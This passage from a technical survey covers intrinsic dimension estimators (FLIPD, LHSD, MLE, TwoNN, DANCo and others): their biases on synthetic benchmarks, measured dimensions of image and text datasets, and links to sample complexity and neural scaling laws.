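d̂(x) = Σ wᵢ·|Xᵢ − x|² / σ², with weights wᵢ proportional to exp(−|Xᵢ − x|²/2σ²) and adding up to 1.

This makes sense because a d-dimensional Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in each direction has a mean squared distance of dσ² from its centre. This also means that FLIPD with this score is a neighbour-distance method. Its weights fade with distance, whereas the MLE has a sharp cut-off at the k-th neighbour. If x is a data point and σ is much smaller than the distance to the nearest other data point, nearly all the weight falls on x, at distance zero, and the estimate drops to 0, the dimension of a finite set of points.

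Trained networks don't reproduce this score exactly. If they did, they would be poor generators because they could only return their training images. Instead, they interpolate between training examples in ways that depend on their architecture, which probably partly explains why FLIPD's results change with the network. Seo and colleagues guarantee accuracy only for the exact formula and leave the additional errors of trained networks to future work.

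### Counting flat directions in the Hessian

In *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Osada (2026) tries to fix a different problem, caused by a large dimension gap. The Hessian here is the matrix H = −∇s, which describes how sharply the log density curves in each direction. When σ is small, the eigenvalues of H form two groups. Those for the d directions along the manifold stay moderate as σ shrinks, while those for the D − d directions across it are close to 1/σ².

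On the manifold, where the score is near zero, FLIPD is approximately the sum of 1 − σ²λ over all D eigenvalues λ. A direction along the manifold contributes about 1 and a direction across it about 0. Small errors add up when there are thousands of directions across the manifold. If the network makes the eigenvalues for those directions 1% too small, each contributes 0.01, and for the pictures of the turning head the 4,095 of them add 41 to an estimate that should be 1.

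Osada's method, the Local Hessian Spectral Dimension (LHSD), counts the small eigenvalues and ignores the exact size of the large ones. It passes each eigenvalue through a filter,

f(λ) = 1 / (1 + (|λ|/κ)ᵖ), with κ = c/σ²,

and adds up the results. The filter is close to 1 for eigenvalues well below the cut-off κ and close to 0 for those well above it. With c = 0.1 and p = 4, settings that Osada uses, an eigenvalue of 1/σ² contributes 0.0001. All 4,095 together then add 0.41, and making each of them 1% smaller raises this only to 0.43. The filter removes nearly all of an error that would have ruined FLIPD's estimate, and on synthetic data with many coordinates and a large gap Osada found much smaller errors than FLIPD's.

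LHSD estimates the filtered sum by multiplying random vectors by the Hessian a few times each, because computing every eigenvalue of a matrix with thousands of rows would be too slow. Five multiplications per vector were enough in Osada's tests, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to D.

The filter works if the cut-off falls in the gap between the two groups of eigenvalues. Osada checks this by measuring the share of eigenvalues near the cut-off, which should be almost zero. But Osada shows that the share is also almost zero when the cut-off has moved past both groups and the filter counts everything, so one also has to look at the eigenvalues themselves.

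The estimate also still depends on scale with the filter. If the data have a Gaussian spread with standard deviation τ in some direction, the blurred data have variance τ² + σ² there, and the eigenvalue is 1/(τ² + σ²). With c = 0.1, this equals the cut-off when τ = 3σ. LHSD therefore counts a direction as part of the manifold if τ is clearly more than three times the noise level σ, and as outside it if τ is clearly less.

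## How large the errors of the estimates are

Measuring an estimator's error requires data of known dimension, which in practice means synthetic data. Binnie and colleagues ran thirteen estimators on a standard collection of spheres, cubes, flat sets, spirals, twisted ribbons and less regular curved sets. The true dimensions ranged from 1 to 70, in 3 to 96 coordinates. They drew 20 samples at each of four sizes: 625, 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 points. Most estimators did well up to about six dimensions and did poorly above that, and none did consistently well on the less regular curved sets. The ESS estimator did well on every other criterion, and Binnie and colleagues recommend it as a standard comparison for future studies.

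Unlike photographs, these samples had no noise, and their true dimension was known, so Binnie and colleagues could compare each estimate with it when choosing settings.

### Too few points and too much edge

The table gives average estimates from one of the thirteen methods, the one that uses the length of the shortest tree connecting the points.

| Dataset | True dimension | Estimate, 625 points | Estimate, 5,000 points |
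|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral curve | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Twisted ribbon (helicoid) | 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Cube | 10 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Cube | 17 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Cube | 24 | 18.0 | 18.7 |
| Cube | 70 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Curved set in 72 coordinates | 12 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Set with uneven density and curvature | 10 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

Eight times as much data corrects the estimates in the first two rows and barely changes the others. The typical distance between neighbours among n points is proportional to n^(−1/d), so going from 625 points to 5,000 cuts it by 65% when d = 2, by 19% when d = 10 and by only 3% when d = 70. For the 70-dimensional cube, more data reduced the standard deviation of the estimates across samples from 3.3 to 1.0, but their average stayed almost 30 dimensions too low, so a narrow spread across repeated samples is no evidence that an estimate is right.

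In a 70-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, two random points are about 3.4 apart on average, and with 5,000 points the nearest neighbour is typically about 2.5 away. A ball of that radius extends far beyond the cube, so the number of points inside it grows much more slowly than r⁷⁰ as its radius r increases, and the dimension estimate comes out low. This happens at nearly every point, because nearly all of a high-dimensional cube's volume is close to its surface. In d dimensions, the share of the volume more than 5% of a side from every face is 0.9ᵈ, which is 81% for d = 2, 35% for d = 10 and 0.06% for d = 70.

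Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) note in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* that methods based on angles tend to overestimate the dimension. DANCo combines angles with distances, which tend to give underestimates, so the errors partly cancel. It is among the most accurate methods on clean benchmarks, including in high dimensions.

Distance methods sometimes overestimate dimension, although many researchers treat underestimation as a general rule because it is so common on these benchmarks. Binnie and colleagues found overestimates on SO(n), the set of all rotations of n-dimensional space, with each rotation recorded as an n×n matrix. These sets have no edge, and the estimates for them were often too high. SO(4) and the six-dimensional sphere have the same dimension, but with 2,500 points from each, the MLE with large neighbourhoods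 was too high on SO(4) and too low on the sphere. The share of points near an edge doesn't always grow with dimension either. In a kind of cylinder made by extending a sphere along a line segment, the share of points near the two ends is the same in every dimension.

Correcting for the expected bias can make an estimate worse. One version of the correlation method adjusts its estimate based on the method's error on a family of reference datasets. The uncorrected method was already accurate on SO(n), so the adjustment would have made it less accurate there. DANCo carries the same risk because it compares the data with artificial samples.

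### Noise

Noise raises most estimates because it spreads the data into directions that the manifold doesn't use. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) reports an extreme example from a calibration run before a study of another subject. The run used 500 points from spheres of known dimension, embedded in 32-dimensional space with noise of 0.05. The TwoNN estimate was 18.7 for a true dimension of 1, and the estimates were roughly 2 to 18 times too high across true dimensions from 1 to 8.

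This result is less surprising when the noise is compared with the spacing between points. Suppose the one-dimensional sphere is a circle of radius 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each coordinate. With 500 random points, the nearest neighbour along the circle is about 0.006 away on average. Noise in 32 coordinates separates two points by about 0.4, more than 60 times as far. TwoNN's two nearest neighbours then carry almost no information about the circle. An estimator would have to use neighbours well beyond the 60th to detect the circle, since about 60 points lie within 0.4 of any given point along the curve.

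Much weaker noise can also change the estimates. Binnie and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 2,500 points from two spheres and SO(4), keeping the settings that had worked best on a clean ten-dimensional sphere. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 significantly changed some estimates, including those of local PCA. Local PCA and one nearest-neighbour method remained accurate under noise on the ten-dimensional sphere but greatly overestimated the dimension of the six-dimensional one. Both spheres lay in 11 coordinates, so noise could add only one dimension to the first but five to the second. A good result under noise therefore means little if the test data have only slightly more coordinates than intrinsic dimensions, since images and network representations usually have many more.

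Noise affected the correlation method least. Binnie and colleagues also created outliers by multiplying the coordinates of some points by random factors between 3 and 6, and most methods handled these well. A few outliers affect only a few neighbourhoods, while noise in every coordinate affects all of them.

Using more distant neighbours reduces the error, as Gride's design suggests it should. Huang and colleagues replaced the nearest-neighbour distance in DANCo's calculation with Gride's ratio and tested both versions on 24 manifolds. With noise at 40% of the typical distance between neighbours, the mean error fell from 27.7% to 17.6%, which is still large for data whose dimension and noise level the researchers chose.

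### Bending and stretching

Curvature affects estimators differently depending on what they measure. Binnie and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from the surface of a doughnut, which has dimension 2. As they enlarged the neighbourhoods, local PCA began to give 3, first around the hole and then further out. The MLE showed no such pattern, and its estimates became more accurate with larger neighbourhoods. Local PCA fits a flat patch to the points, so any bending adds to its error. The MLE uses only distances from one point, and bending shortens these slightly whichever way the surface curves.

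A doughnut is a mild test because it has only two dimensions. Das, Iosue and Albert (2026), in *HomID*, built a harder one to study anisotropy, which here means that a manifold bends by different amounts in different directions. They used three families of manifolds:

- Stiefel manifolds, which contain every way of choosing a given number of perpendicular unit vectors.
- Grassmannians, which contain every flat subspace of a given dimension.
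- Flag manifolds, which here contain every choice of two perpendicular subspaces.

They recorded each of the first two in two different sets of coordinates, which makes five test sets. In each set, every point has the same surroundings, so uneven density, edges and changes in curvature can't explain the errors. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true dimension, ignoring whether each estimate was too high or too low.

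| Estimator | Best of the five sets | Worst of the five sets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 9% | 16% | 12% |
| Local PCA | 7% | 21% | 12% |
| MLE | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| ABID (angles between neighbours) | 13% | 37% | 21% |
| Correlation method | 70% | 82% | 75% |
| DANCo | 13% | 547% | 122% |

All six methods did worst on the flag manifolds. DANCo's error there was 547%, which must be an overestimate because an estimate can't be more than 100% too low. That makes its estimate about six and a half times the true dimension. Its error on the other four sets was between 13% and 19%. Because DANCo is slow, Das and colleagues ran it with fewer neighbours and a narrower range of settings than most of the other methods. Better settings might have avoided the failure, but a user couldn't have detected it from a single DANCo estimate.

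The correlation method's error was about the same on all five sets, so the cause is probably the method or its default settings rather than any particular shape. Binnie and colleagues, by contrast, found the same method accurate on SO(n) and the most resistant to noise.

Das and colleagues also compared each set with spheres of the same intrinsic and ambient dimensions. The estimators almost always did worse on the new manifolds, except on one of the two versions of the Grassmannian. Both versions have the same intrinsic dimension, so the coordinates used to record the data can affect the error.

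The evidence that anisotropy causes these errors is suggestive but incomplete, and Das and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. Multiplying each coordinate of a sphere by a slightly different random factor made the estimates worse. The same treatment hardly changed the results on the new manifolds, perhaps because they were already anisotropic. For local PCA, uneven bending could plausibly explain the errors. In a neighbourhood of radius ε, the variance along the manifold is proportional to ε², while bending adds variance proportional to ε⁴ in other directions. If the bending is uneven, these extra variances create their own drops in the eigenvalues, and local PCA can pick one of those instead of the drop that marks the manifold's dimension. On one version of the Grassmannian, the sharpest drop did come at the wrong dimension.

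Points can also differ in overall size, for example because some photographs have more contrast than others. Huang and colleagues call this sample-amplitude heterogeneity. They generated 70-dimensional Gaussian data in 100 coordinates and multiplied each point by its own random factor, which leaves the dimension at 70. The original version of DANCo gave an estimate of 22.8. It gave 71.9 after they divided the factors out again, so the varying sizes caused nearly all of the error. The factors are unknown in real data, but a modified version that lets the average angle between neighbours differ from the reference value gave 66.7 on the same generated data without using them. In four trained image networks, at the layer where the modified estimate peaked, the original estimate was 100 to 214 dimensions lower.

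### Neighbourhood size and other settings

The number of neighbours, k, can limit how large an estimate can be, which Binnie and colleagues call throttling. Local PCA can't find more dimensions than it has neighbours, so k must grow at least in proportion to the dimension d. Some methods have a much lower limit. One links each point to its k nearest neighbours and compares the number of points within one link with the number within two. The second number can be at most about k times the first, so the estimate can't exceed about log₂ k, which is 4.3 for 20 neighbours. Another method, WODCap, uses the overlap of two such neighbourhoods. It needs about 19 neighbours to return an estimate of 2 dimensions, 528 for 20, and 2.6 × 10¹⁴ for 200.

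A ceiling of this kind probably explains why local PCA had an average error of exactly 891.00 on three different datasets in Osada's comparison of estimators, where the true dimension was 900. One of the datasets had only 1,024 coordinates, so the estimate there could not have been 891 too high. It must have been 9, the most that ten neighbours allow. An estimate just below the number of neighbours reflects that setting rather than the data, and Binnie and colleagues want software to warn users when they get one.

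Binnie and colleagues also tested eight of local PCA's rules for picking out the large eigenvalues, all with their default settings. On 5,000 noiseless points from a flat 20-dimensional set, which is about the easiest test possible, the estimates ranged from 1.0 to 20.0. On a curved six-dimensional set, two rules that share a default parameter of 0.05 gave 11.1 and 5.9, because the parameter means something different in each.

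The error of local PCA depends heavily on its settings. Binnie and colleagues report two figures for each method, one with the best settings for each dataset and one with a single choice for the whole collection. With 5,000 points and the best settings, local PCA gave exactly 6 for the six-dimensional set and exactly 12 for a related 12-dimensional one. With the single choice, it gave 11 and 23. Only the second pair shows what a user could expect, because finding the best settings required knowing each dataset's true dimension. Even the single choice was made using the true dimensions of the whole collection. TwoNN, Gride and the tree method lost much less accuracy with a single choice, at least on low-dimensional data, mainly because they have only one or two settings.

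### The participation ratio in small samples

The participation ratio has a sample-size problem of its own, and it can be worked out on paper. For centred data, its denominator equals the average squared inner product over all pairs of points, including each point paired with itself. Self-pairs make up only 1/n of the total, but each is typically larger than an ordinary pair by a factor of about PR, the true participation ratio. They inflate the denominator and lower the result. For roughly Gaussian data,

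1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/PR + 1/n.

If the true participation ratio is 100, a sample of 100 points gives about 50 and a sample of 1,000 gives about 91. Someone comparing a class of 100 images with a class of 1,000 could therefore find a large difference in dimension where none exists. Leaving out the self-pairs removes most of the bias, as does subtracting 1/n from the inverse of the sample value, where n is the sample size. Chun and colleagues (2025) propose a bias-corrected participation ratio. No correction helps much when the sample value is close to n, because the result depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

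### Estimators built on generative models

Methods that use generative models can make even larger errors when the dimension gap is large. Osada tested several of them on synthetic data in 3,072 coordinates, the same number as in a CIFAR-10 image. Two of the four datasets had dimension 900 throughout, and the other two combined pieces of dimension 10, 80 and 200. The table gives the average absolute error, measured in dimensions.

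| Estimator | Flat, 900 | Nonlinear, 900 | Flat, 10 + 80 + 200 | Nonlinear, 10 + 80 + 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | 825 | 824 | 76 | 75 |
| Local PCA | 891 | 891 | 78 | 74 |
| Normal bundle | 2,171 | 2,171 | 2,949 | 2,986 |
| LIDL | 2,176 | 2,171 | 2,007 | 454 |
| FLIPD | 8 | 783 | 256 | 1,241 |
| LHSD | 12 | 19 | 5 | 5 |

The normal-bundle method's error of 2,171 means that it estimated 3,071 dimensions, counting all but one of the 3,072 directions as part of the manifold. FLIPD was the most accurate method on the flat 900-dimensional set but failed on the nonlinear one. ESS, the best all-round method in Binnie and colleagues' survey, estimated about 75 dimensions when the true number was 900. Its error on the mixed sets was about 75, but answering 80 every time would give an average error of 63 if the three pieces have equal numbers of points.

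Osada developed LHSD, and developers usually know best how to tune their own methods, so LHSD's lead over the other methods needs an independent check. The other methods' failures are more informative, because some of their errors are close to the largest possible.

Tempczyk and colleagues (2026), who include some of the inventors of LIDL, argue in *Why we need new benchmarks for local intrinsic dimension estimation* that existing tests can mislead. In Das and colleagues' summary, a method may score well because its network happens to suit one kind of data, in which case the score is a poor measure of how well the method estimates dimension. For example, an image network may do well on images for reasons that don't carry over to sound or tables of measurements. Tempczyk and colleagues propose testing each method on several kinds of data and applying controlled transformations.

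Controlled transformations are especially useful because they also work on data of unknown dimension. Stretching every image in a fixed, reversible way leaves the dimension unchanged, so a good estimate should stay the same. Das and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. In the MNIST example they show, the MLE's estimate changed little when they stretched the data unevenly, and adding noise altered it only when the noise was about as large as the images. This shows that the estimate is stable, but not that it is correct, since the estimate for the 70-dimensional cube was stable and still wrong.

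### What to look for in a reported estimate

A single dimension estimate from one method at one setting is hard to interpret. Binnie and colleagues recommend using several estimators and a range of settings. The estimators should rely on different information, such as distances, angles and local flatness, because two distance methods will often make the same mistake. The estimate should also be plotted against neighbourhood size and against sample size. If it is still changing at the full sample size, there are too few data. A flat curve is only weak evidence of accuracy, because in high dimensions the estimate may be changing too slowly to notice.

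The most useful addition is a test on synthetic data with the same number of points and coordinates as the real data and a similar amount of noise. It shows what the estimator returns for each true dimension. Adly's calibration is a good example. Adly set a limit of 50% on the mean relative error beforehand and, when the estimators exceeded it, drew no conclusions from the dimensions already measured in the trained networks. Without this test, a study might have reported 18.7 dimensions as a finding.

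The synthetic data should include more than one shape. In the first table above, the tree method with 625 points gives 14.1 for a curved 12-dimensional set and 13.7 for a 17-dimensional cube. An estimate of 14 from 625 real points is therefore compatible with either dimension and should be reported as a range.

The order of two estimates can be right even if both values are wrong. The tree method ranks the cubes of dimension 10, 17, 24 and 70 correctly at every sample size, although it estimates the dimension of the 70-dimensional cube as about 40. The ranking is correct because the cubes have the same shape and the bias changes smoothly with dimension. The order can reverse between different shapes, as it does for the 12-dimensional set and the 17-dimensional cube. Unequal sample sizes can also hide a real difference. The estimate for the twisted ribbon, which has dimension 2, is 2.8 from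 625 points, while the estimate for a flat three-dimensional set is 2.9 from 5,000 points.

A ranking by estimated intrinsic dimension is most reliable when the datasets are of the same kind, with equal sample sizes, the same preprocessing and similar noise, and the difference between their estimates is clearly larger than the spread across repeated samples. Photographs of two kinds of animal from one collection may meet these conditions, but photographs and handwritten digits probably don't. Two layers of a network probably don't either, because each layer bends and stretches the data differently. A ranking is also more reliable if a distance method and an angle method agree on it, because their errors tend to go in opposite directions.

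## Measured dimensions of image and text data, and what they predict about learning

The usual figures for image datasets come from *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which applied the MLE with harmonic averaging to seven standard datasets. *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning* (Konz, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used the same estimator on medical scans. For text, *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) estimated the dimension of activations in GPT-2, an early language model, using TwoNN and close variants.

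| Data | Sample | Estimator | Estimated dimension | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Whole dataset | MLE, k = 3 to 20 | 7–13 | Pope and colleagues |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Whole dataset | MLE, k = 3 to 20 | 9–19 | Pope and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Whole dataset | MLE, k = 3 to 20 | 13–26 | Pope and colleagues |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | Whole dataset, about 1.3 million | MLE, k = 3 to 20 | 26–43 | Pope and colleagues |
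| OAI (knee X-rays) | 7,500 images | MLE, k = 20 | 13 | Konz and colleagues |
| MURA (bone and joint X-rays) | 7,500 images | MLE, k = 20 | 14 | Konz and colleagues |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 7,500 images | MLE, k = 20 | 20 | Konz and colleagues |
| GPT-2 activations, many texts | 10,000 texts, last token of each | TwoNN type | Above 90 | Sharma and Kaplan |
| GPT-2 activations, one passage | 1,024 tokens | TwoNN type | About 7 | Sharma and Kaplan |

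An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 values, so even 43 dimensions is about 0.03% of the total. All these estimates are far below the number of coordinates, but they have little else in common.

The estimated dimension depends on which items are sampled. Sharma and Kaplan got about 7 from one passage and more than 90 across passages, and concluded that a single dimension may not describe the data well. Pope and colleagues got only 15 to 22 for pairs of ImageNet classes with the images shrunk to 32×32. Shrinking probably isn't the main reason these estimates are low, because Konz and colleagues found that resizing images had little effect on the estimate. *3L-D* (2026), a dataset of video frames filmed in low light, has a lower estimated dimension than the standard collections, as expected when successive frames are nearly the same.

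### How far estimators disagree

Pope and colleagues also ran three other estimators on four of the datasets. One, GeoMLE, is a version of the MLE designed to correct for curvature and uneven density. Another, a graph method, measures distances along chains of neighbouring images.

| Estimator | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE, k = 5 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| GeoMLE | 25 | 21 | 93 | 96 |
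| TwoNN | 15 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Graph distance | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Even the order of the four datasets depends on the estimator, with MNIST having the lowest dimension according to the MLE and the highest according to TwoNN. Pope and colleagues rejected TwoNN partly because it gave MNIST a higher dimension than CIFAR-100, which contradicts intuition. Their suspicion is reasonable, but results from an estimator chosen because it matches intuition can't be used as evidence for that intuition.

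Estimates disagree even when the data is restricted to one digit. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight methods on 6,742 images of the digit 1. Six of them gave between 7.9 and 13.0, local PCA gave 15.4, and a version of PCA that adjusts for curvature gave 84.7. Estimates from the same methods ranged from 3.5 (TwoNN) to 25.7 on 698 pictures of a sculpted face, where the camera position and lighting supply three degrees of freedom. The diffusion-based method FLIPD gave about 130 for all of MNIST.

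The MLE gives repeatable results. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of MNIST at 7 to 12, depending on k, which is almost what Pope and colleagues had found. The disagreement is therefore mostly between methods. Das and colleagues suggest that either the manifold hypothesis is wrong for such data or each method has its own biases. The errors on synthetic data show that the methods do have biases, whether or not the manifold hypothesis holds.

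### A check on generated images

Nobody could check these figures against a true value, so Pope and colleagues generated images whose dimension has a known upper bound. They used BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture, and fixed most of the numbers at zero. The number of inputs left free is the upper bound, because pictures that depend on eight numbers, for example, can't vary in more than eight directions. The table gives MLE estimates for 10,000 generated pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog.

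| Free inputs | Estimate, k = 5 | Estimate, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 15.7 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

The estimates follow the number of free inputs quite well up to about 16, though with k = 20 they exceed the ceiling by up to 50%. With ten free inputs, TwoNN and GeoMLE gave estimates that were far too high, and the graph method gave one that was far too low. These errors are a better reason to prefer the MLE than intuition about MNIST.

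But the estimate rises by only 4 or 5 from 32 free inputs to 64, and not at all from 64 to 128. The additional inputs may have little effect on the generated images, or the estimator may fail to detect that effect. The estimates of about 40 for a 70-dimensional cube suggest that the estimator is at least partly responsible. A set of photographs with an estimate of 30 could therefore have 30 dimensions or more than 100. The ImageNet estimate of 43 used far more pictures, but more data help very little in high dimensions, so it is safer to treat 43 as a rough lower bound.

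### Classes with different dimensions

A single estimate also can't fully describe a dataset whose intrinsic dimension varies from one part to another. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) argues that image datasets usually vary in this way. It proposes that images lie on several separate manifolds, roughly one per class, with different dimensions. For example, drawing an 8 probably takes more factors of variation than drawing a 1, and any smooth path from a 2 to an 8 passes through shapes that are neither.

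To test whether the classes are separate, they trained one image generator per class, using the same total computation as a single generator for all classes. A typical generator maps a connected set of inputs continuously to images, so its outputs are connected too. If the real classes are separate, a single generator has to produce some pictures that fall between them, and training one per class should give better pictures. On MNIST, this lowered a common measure of error in generated images from 19.1 to 13.5. The error rose to 23.7 when they split the images into random groups instead, so having more generators does not by itself explain the improvement. CIFAR-100 was an exception, which they attribute to its small number of images per class.

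They then ran the MLE on each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN, and much more than they varied between random subsets of the same class.

Pooling such classes can give a misleading estimate. Brown and colleagues generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers with all of a generator's inputs free, and another 64,000 with only one free. The MLE gave 22 for the first set and 3 for the second, which is too high for pictures that depend on one number. For the two sets together it gave 5, because of harmonic averaging. If each picture's neighbours come from its own set, the pooled estimate is 2/(1/22 + 1/3), or about 5.3, which is dominated by the low-dimensional set and describes neither. The standard definition of dimension gives a different answer, since Schulte and Rügamer point out that the dimension of a union is that of its highest-dimensional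 part.

A class's estimated dimension only weakly predicts its errors. On CIFAR-100, classes with higher estimates had lower accuracy, but the correlation was only −0.24 to −0.27, so dimension accounted for 6% to 8% of the variation in accuracy. Giving high-dimensional classes more weight in training raised accuracy from 61.38% to 61.77%.

### Why dimension should govern the number of examples

Suppose a learner can label a new image reliably only if it has seen a training image within distance ε. A line of length 1 then requires about 1/ε examples, a square of side 1 about 1/ε², and a d-dimensional set about ε^(−d), regardless of how many pixels each image has. With ε = 1/4, this is 16 examples for d = 2, about 1,000 for d = 5, and 67 million for d = 13, the highest MLE figure for MNIST.

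Networks learn MNIST almost perfectly from 60,000 images, so they don't need such a dense covering. The argument describes the worst case, where labels could change anywhere. Real labels mostly stay the same over long distances, and networks can use that.

Inverting the formula gives a typical spacing of N^(−1/d) for N examples, the same relation that limits how much extra data can improve dimension estimates. *MGPO* (2026), a method for condensing datasets, uses this relation to compare 200 images per ImageNet class with the full 1,300 or so. For d between 26 and 43, the formula gives a spacing only 4% to 7% wider with 200 images, although the paper gives 7% to 13%. In high dimensions, even the full dataset covers the space very loosely, and discarding most of it loosens the covering only slightly.

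All of this assumes that the new image comes from the same set as the training images. If it lies at a distance δ from the manifold, no training image on the manifold can be closer to it than δ, however many there are. The intrinsic dimension therefore determines how quickly more data help along the manifold, but not how a network behaves away from it. Every experiment below uses test data from the same source as the training data, except for one set of attacks on medical and natural images.

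### Tests with controlled dimension

Pope and colleagues tested the prediction by training a standard classifier, ResNet-18, to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles. They used 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs and kept the pictures at 32×32 pixels. With more free inputs, the classifier needed more training pictures to reach the same test error. They then kept all 128 inputs free and varied the width of the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels, which made almost no difference to the number of training pictures needed.

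This is good evidence that the number of pixels matters little, and it doesn't rely on an estimator, because the researchers set the number of inputs themselves. But letting more inputs vary also makes the pictures more varied overall, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of directions from that of the amount of variation.

Pope and colleagues also added noise to CIFAR-10 in 256 to 2,560 directions. The estimate with k = 5 rose from 28 to 197, and the number of examples needed mostly rose with it. It is less certain that dimension explains this result, since noise also hides the objects. For pairs of classes from four real datasets, the number of examples needed again mostly rose with the estimated dimension, though some of the learning curves crossed when there were few examples. They conclude that dimension is one of several influences on learning.

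### Natural and medical images

Other influences on accuracy can outweigh intrinsic dimension, as medical images show. Konz and colleagues trained classifiers on 2,000 images from each of several datasets. For each additional dimension, accuracy was about 1.9 percentage points lower among the radiological datasets and about 0.75 points lower among the natural-image datasets. The relation was nearly linear within each group, though each group had only a few datasets. Dimension did not predict difficulty across the groups, since the knee X-rays, with 13 dimensions, were harder to classify than ImageNet, with 43.

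The drop per dimension also depends on the choice of label. When Konz and colleagues trained models to predict a different diagnosis on three of the medical datasets, it fell from about 2.0 points to 1.2 for ResNet-18. The estimated dimension stays the same when the labels change, because the estimator doesn't use them.

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, therefore added a second quantity, label sharpness, written K. They take 1,000 images and find the two with different labels that are closest together. K is one divided by the distance between them. A small tumour can change the diagnosis while leaving most of a scan the same, and K was typically about 2.5 times as high for medical images as for natural ones. Their formula for the test loss L with N training images is

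L ≈ constant · K · N^(−1/d).

Konz and Mazurowski tested the formula with six networks on seven radiological and four natural datasets. Loss rose with dimension in both groups, and including K made the formula fit better for every network. But K multiplies the loss, so on a logarithmic plot it moves the whole curve up without making it steeper. K can therefore explain why medical images have a higher loss at the same dimension, but not why the logarithm of their loss also rises faster with dimension. Konz and Mazurowski accept that other causes may contribute.

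They also attacked the trained networks with FGSM, a quick method that shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. The attacks typically did more damage for datasets with higher label sharpness, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.77 depending on the network and the attack size. Medical classifiers were generally more vulnerable.

This result counts against using intrinsic dimension to predict robustness. The radiological datasets tend to have lower dimensions than the natural ones, yet classifiers trained on them were easier to fool. The dimension gap can't explain the difference either, because every image had at least 50,176 pixel values, so a difference of 30 in d changes the gap by less than 0.1%.

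Label sharpness may not be the cause, however. Konz and Mazurowski argue that a network trained on enough data becomes about as steep as the true labels, and that a smaller change to the input can change a steeper network's output. But their proof covers steepness only between points on the data manifold. An attack can move an input off the manifold, where the training data don't limit how steep the network is.

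### Dimension and scaling exponents

The loss of a network often falls as a power of its size, L ∝ P^(−α), where P is the number of parameters. Sharma and Kaplan proposed that the data's dimension determines the exponent α. Imagine that the network divides a d-dimensional manifold into P cells and fits a linear function in each, meaning a sloping line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The cells have width s = P^(−1/d). The error of a linear fit to a smooth function is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴, which gives

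L ∝ P^(−4/d), or α ≈ 4/d.

Sharma and Kaplan tested their theory by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. 4/α closely matched the dimension that TwoNN found in the students' last hidden layer. In a harder test, the teacher was the sum of two functions of separate inputs. The measured dimension was the sum of the two functions' dimensions, but 4/α matched only the larger one, as they had predicted for a network that learns the two parts separately.

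The theory also fitted CIFAR-10 well, but not language. The exponent for GPT-type models is about 0.076, so 4/α is about 53, while the measured dimension was above 90. Sharma and Kaplan note that the theory strictly requires only that d be at least 4/α, which is true here. A measured dimension of 60 or 600 would also have met this condition, so it is a weak test.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the theory to the amount of training data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). Their proof explicitly assumes that training and test points come from the same manifold. Teacher and student networks again followed the predicted relation, but the researchers call it "less clear" on standard image datasets. Merging classes into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, while changing the images or adding noise affected them strongly. This supports the idea that the exponent depends mainly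 on the inputs.

Some researchers now use the relation to infer the dimension from the exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports an exponent of about 0.54 for dataset size and concludes that the manifold of molecules has a low dimension. With the usual factor of 4, the relation gives d ≥ 4/0.54, or about 7.4. This is a lower bound, so without further assumptions it doesn't show that the dimension is low. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the manifold account as one of at least three explanations of such scaling and describes the causes as poorly understood.

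### The dimension of a training run

A separate line of work measures the dimension of the path that a network's parameters take during training. The parameters jump about, and the points they visit can form a fractal, a set whose dimension needn't be a whole number. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal, Lou and colleagues, 2021) linked this dimension to the generalization gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new test data. A path of lower dimension should have a smaller gap. The path's dimension has no direct connection with the dimension of the data, although its estimator is related to the tree method described earlier.

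Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* and found that training settings confounded the correlation. A setting like the learning rate can change both the path and the gap, so the two may move together without either predicting the other. The path's dimension also failed to predict generalization for networks that started from poor initial parameters. *Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (2020) described an earlier measure, which compared the complexity of a network's decision boundary with that of the data. It was not competitive with the best methods in a contest on predicting generalization, and its results were unstable.

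## Dimension across the layers of a network, and whether the estimates track it

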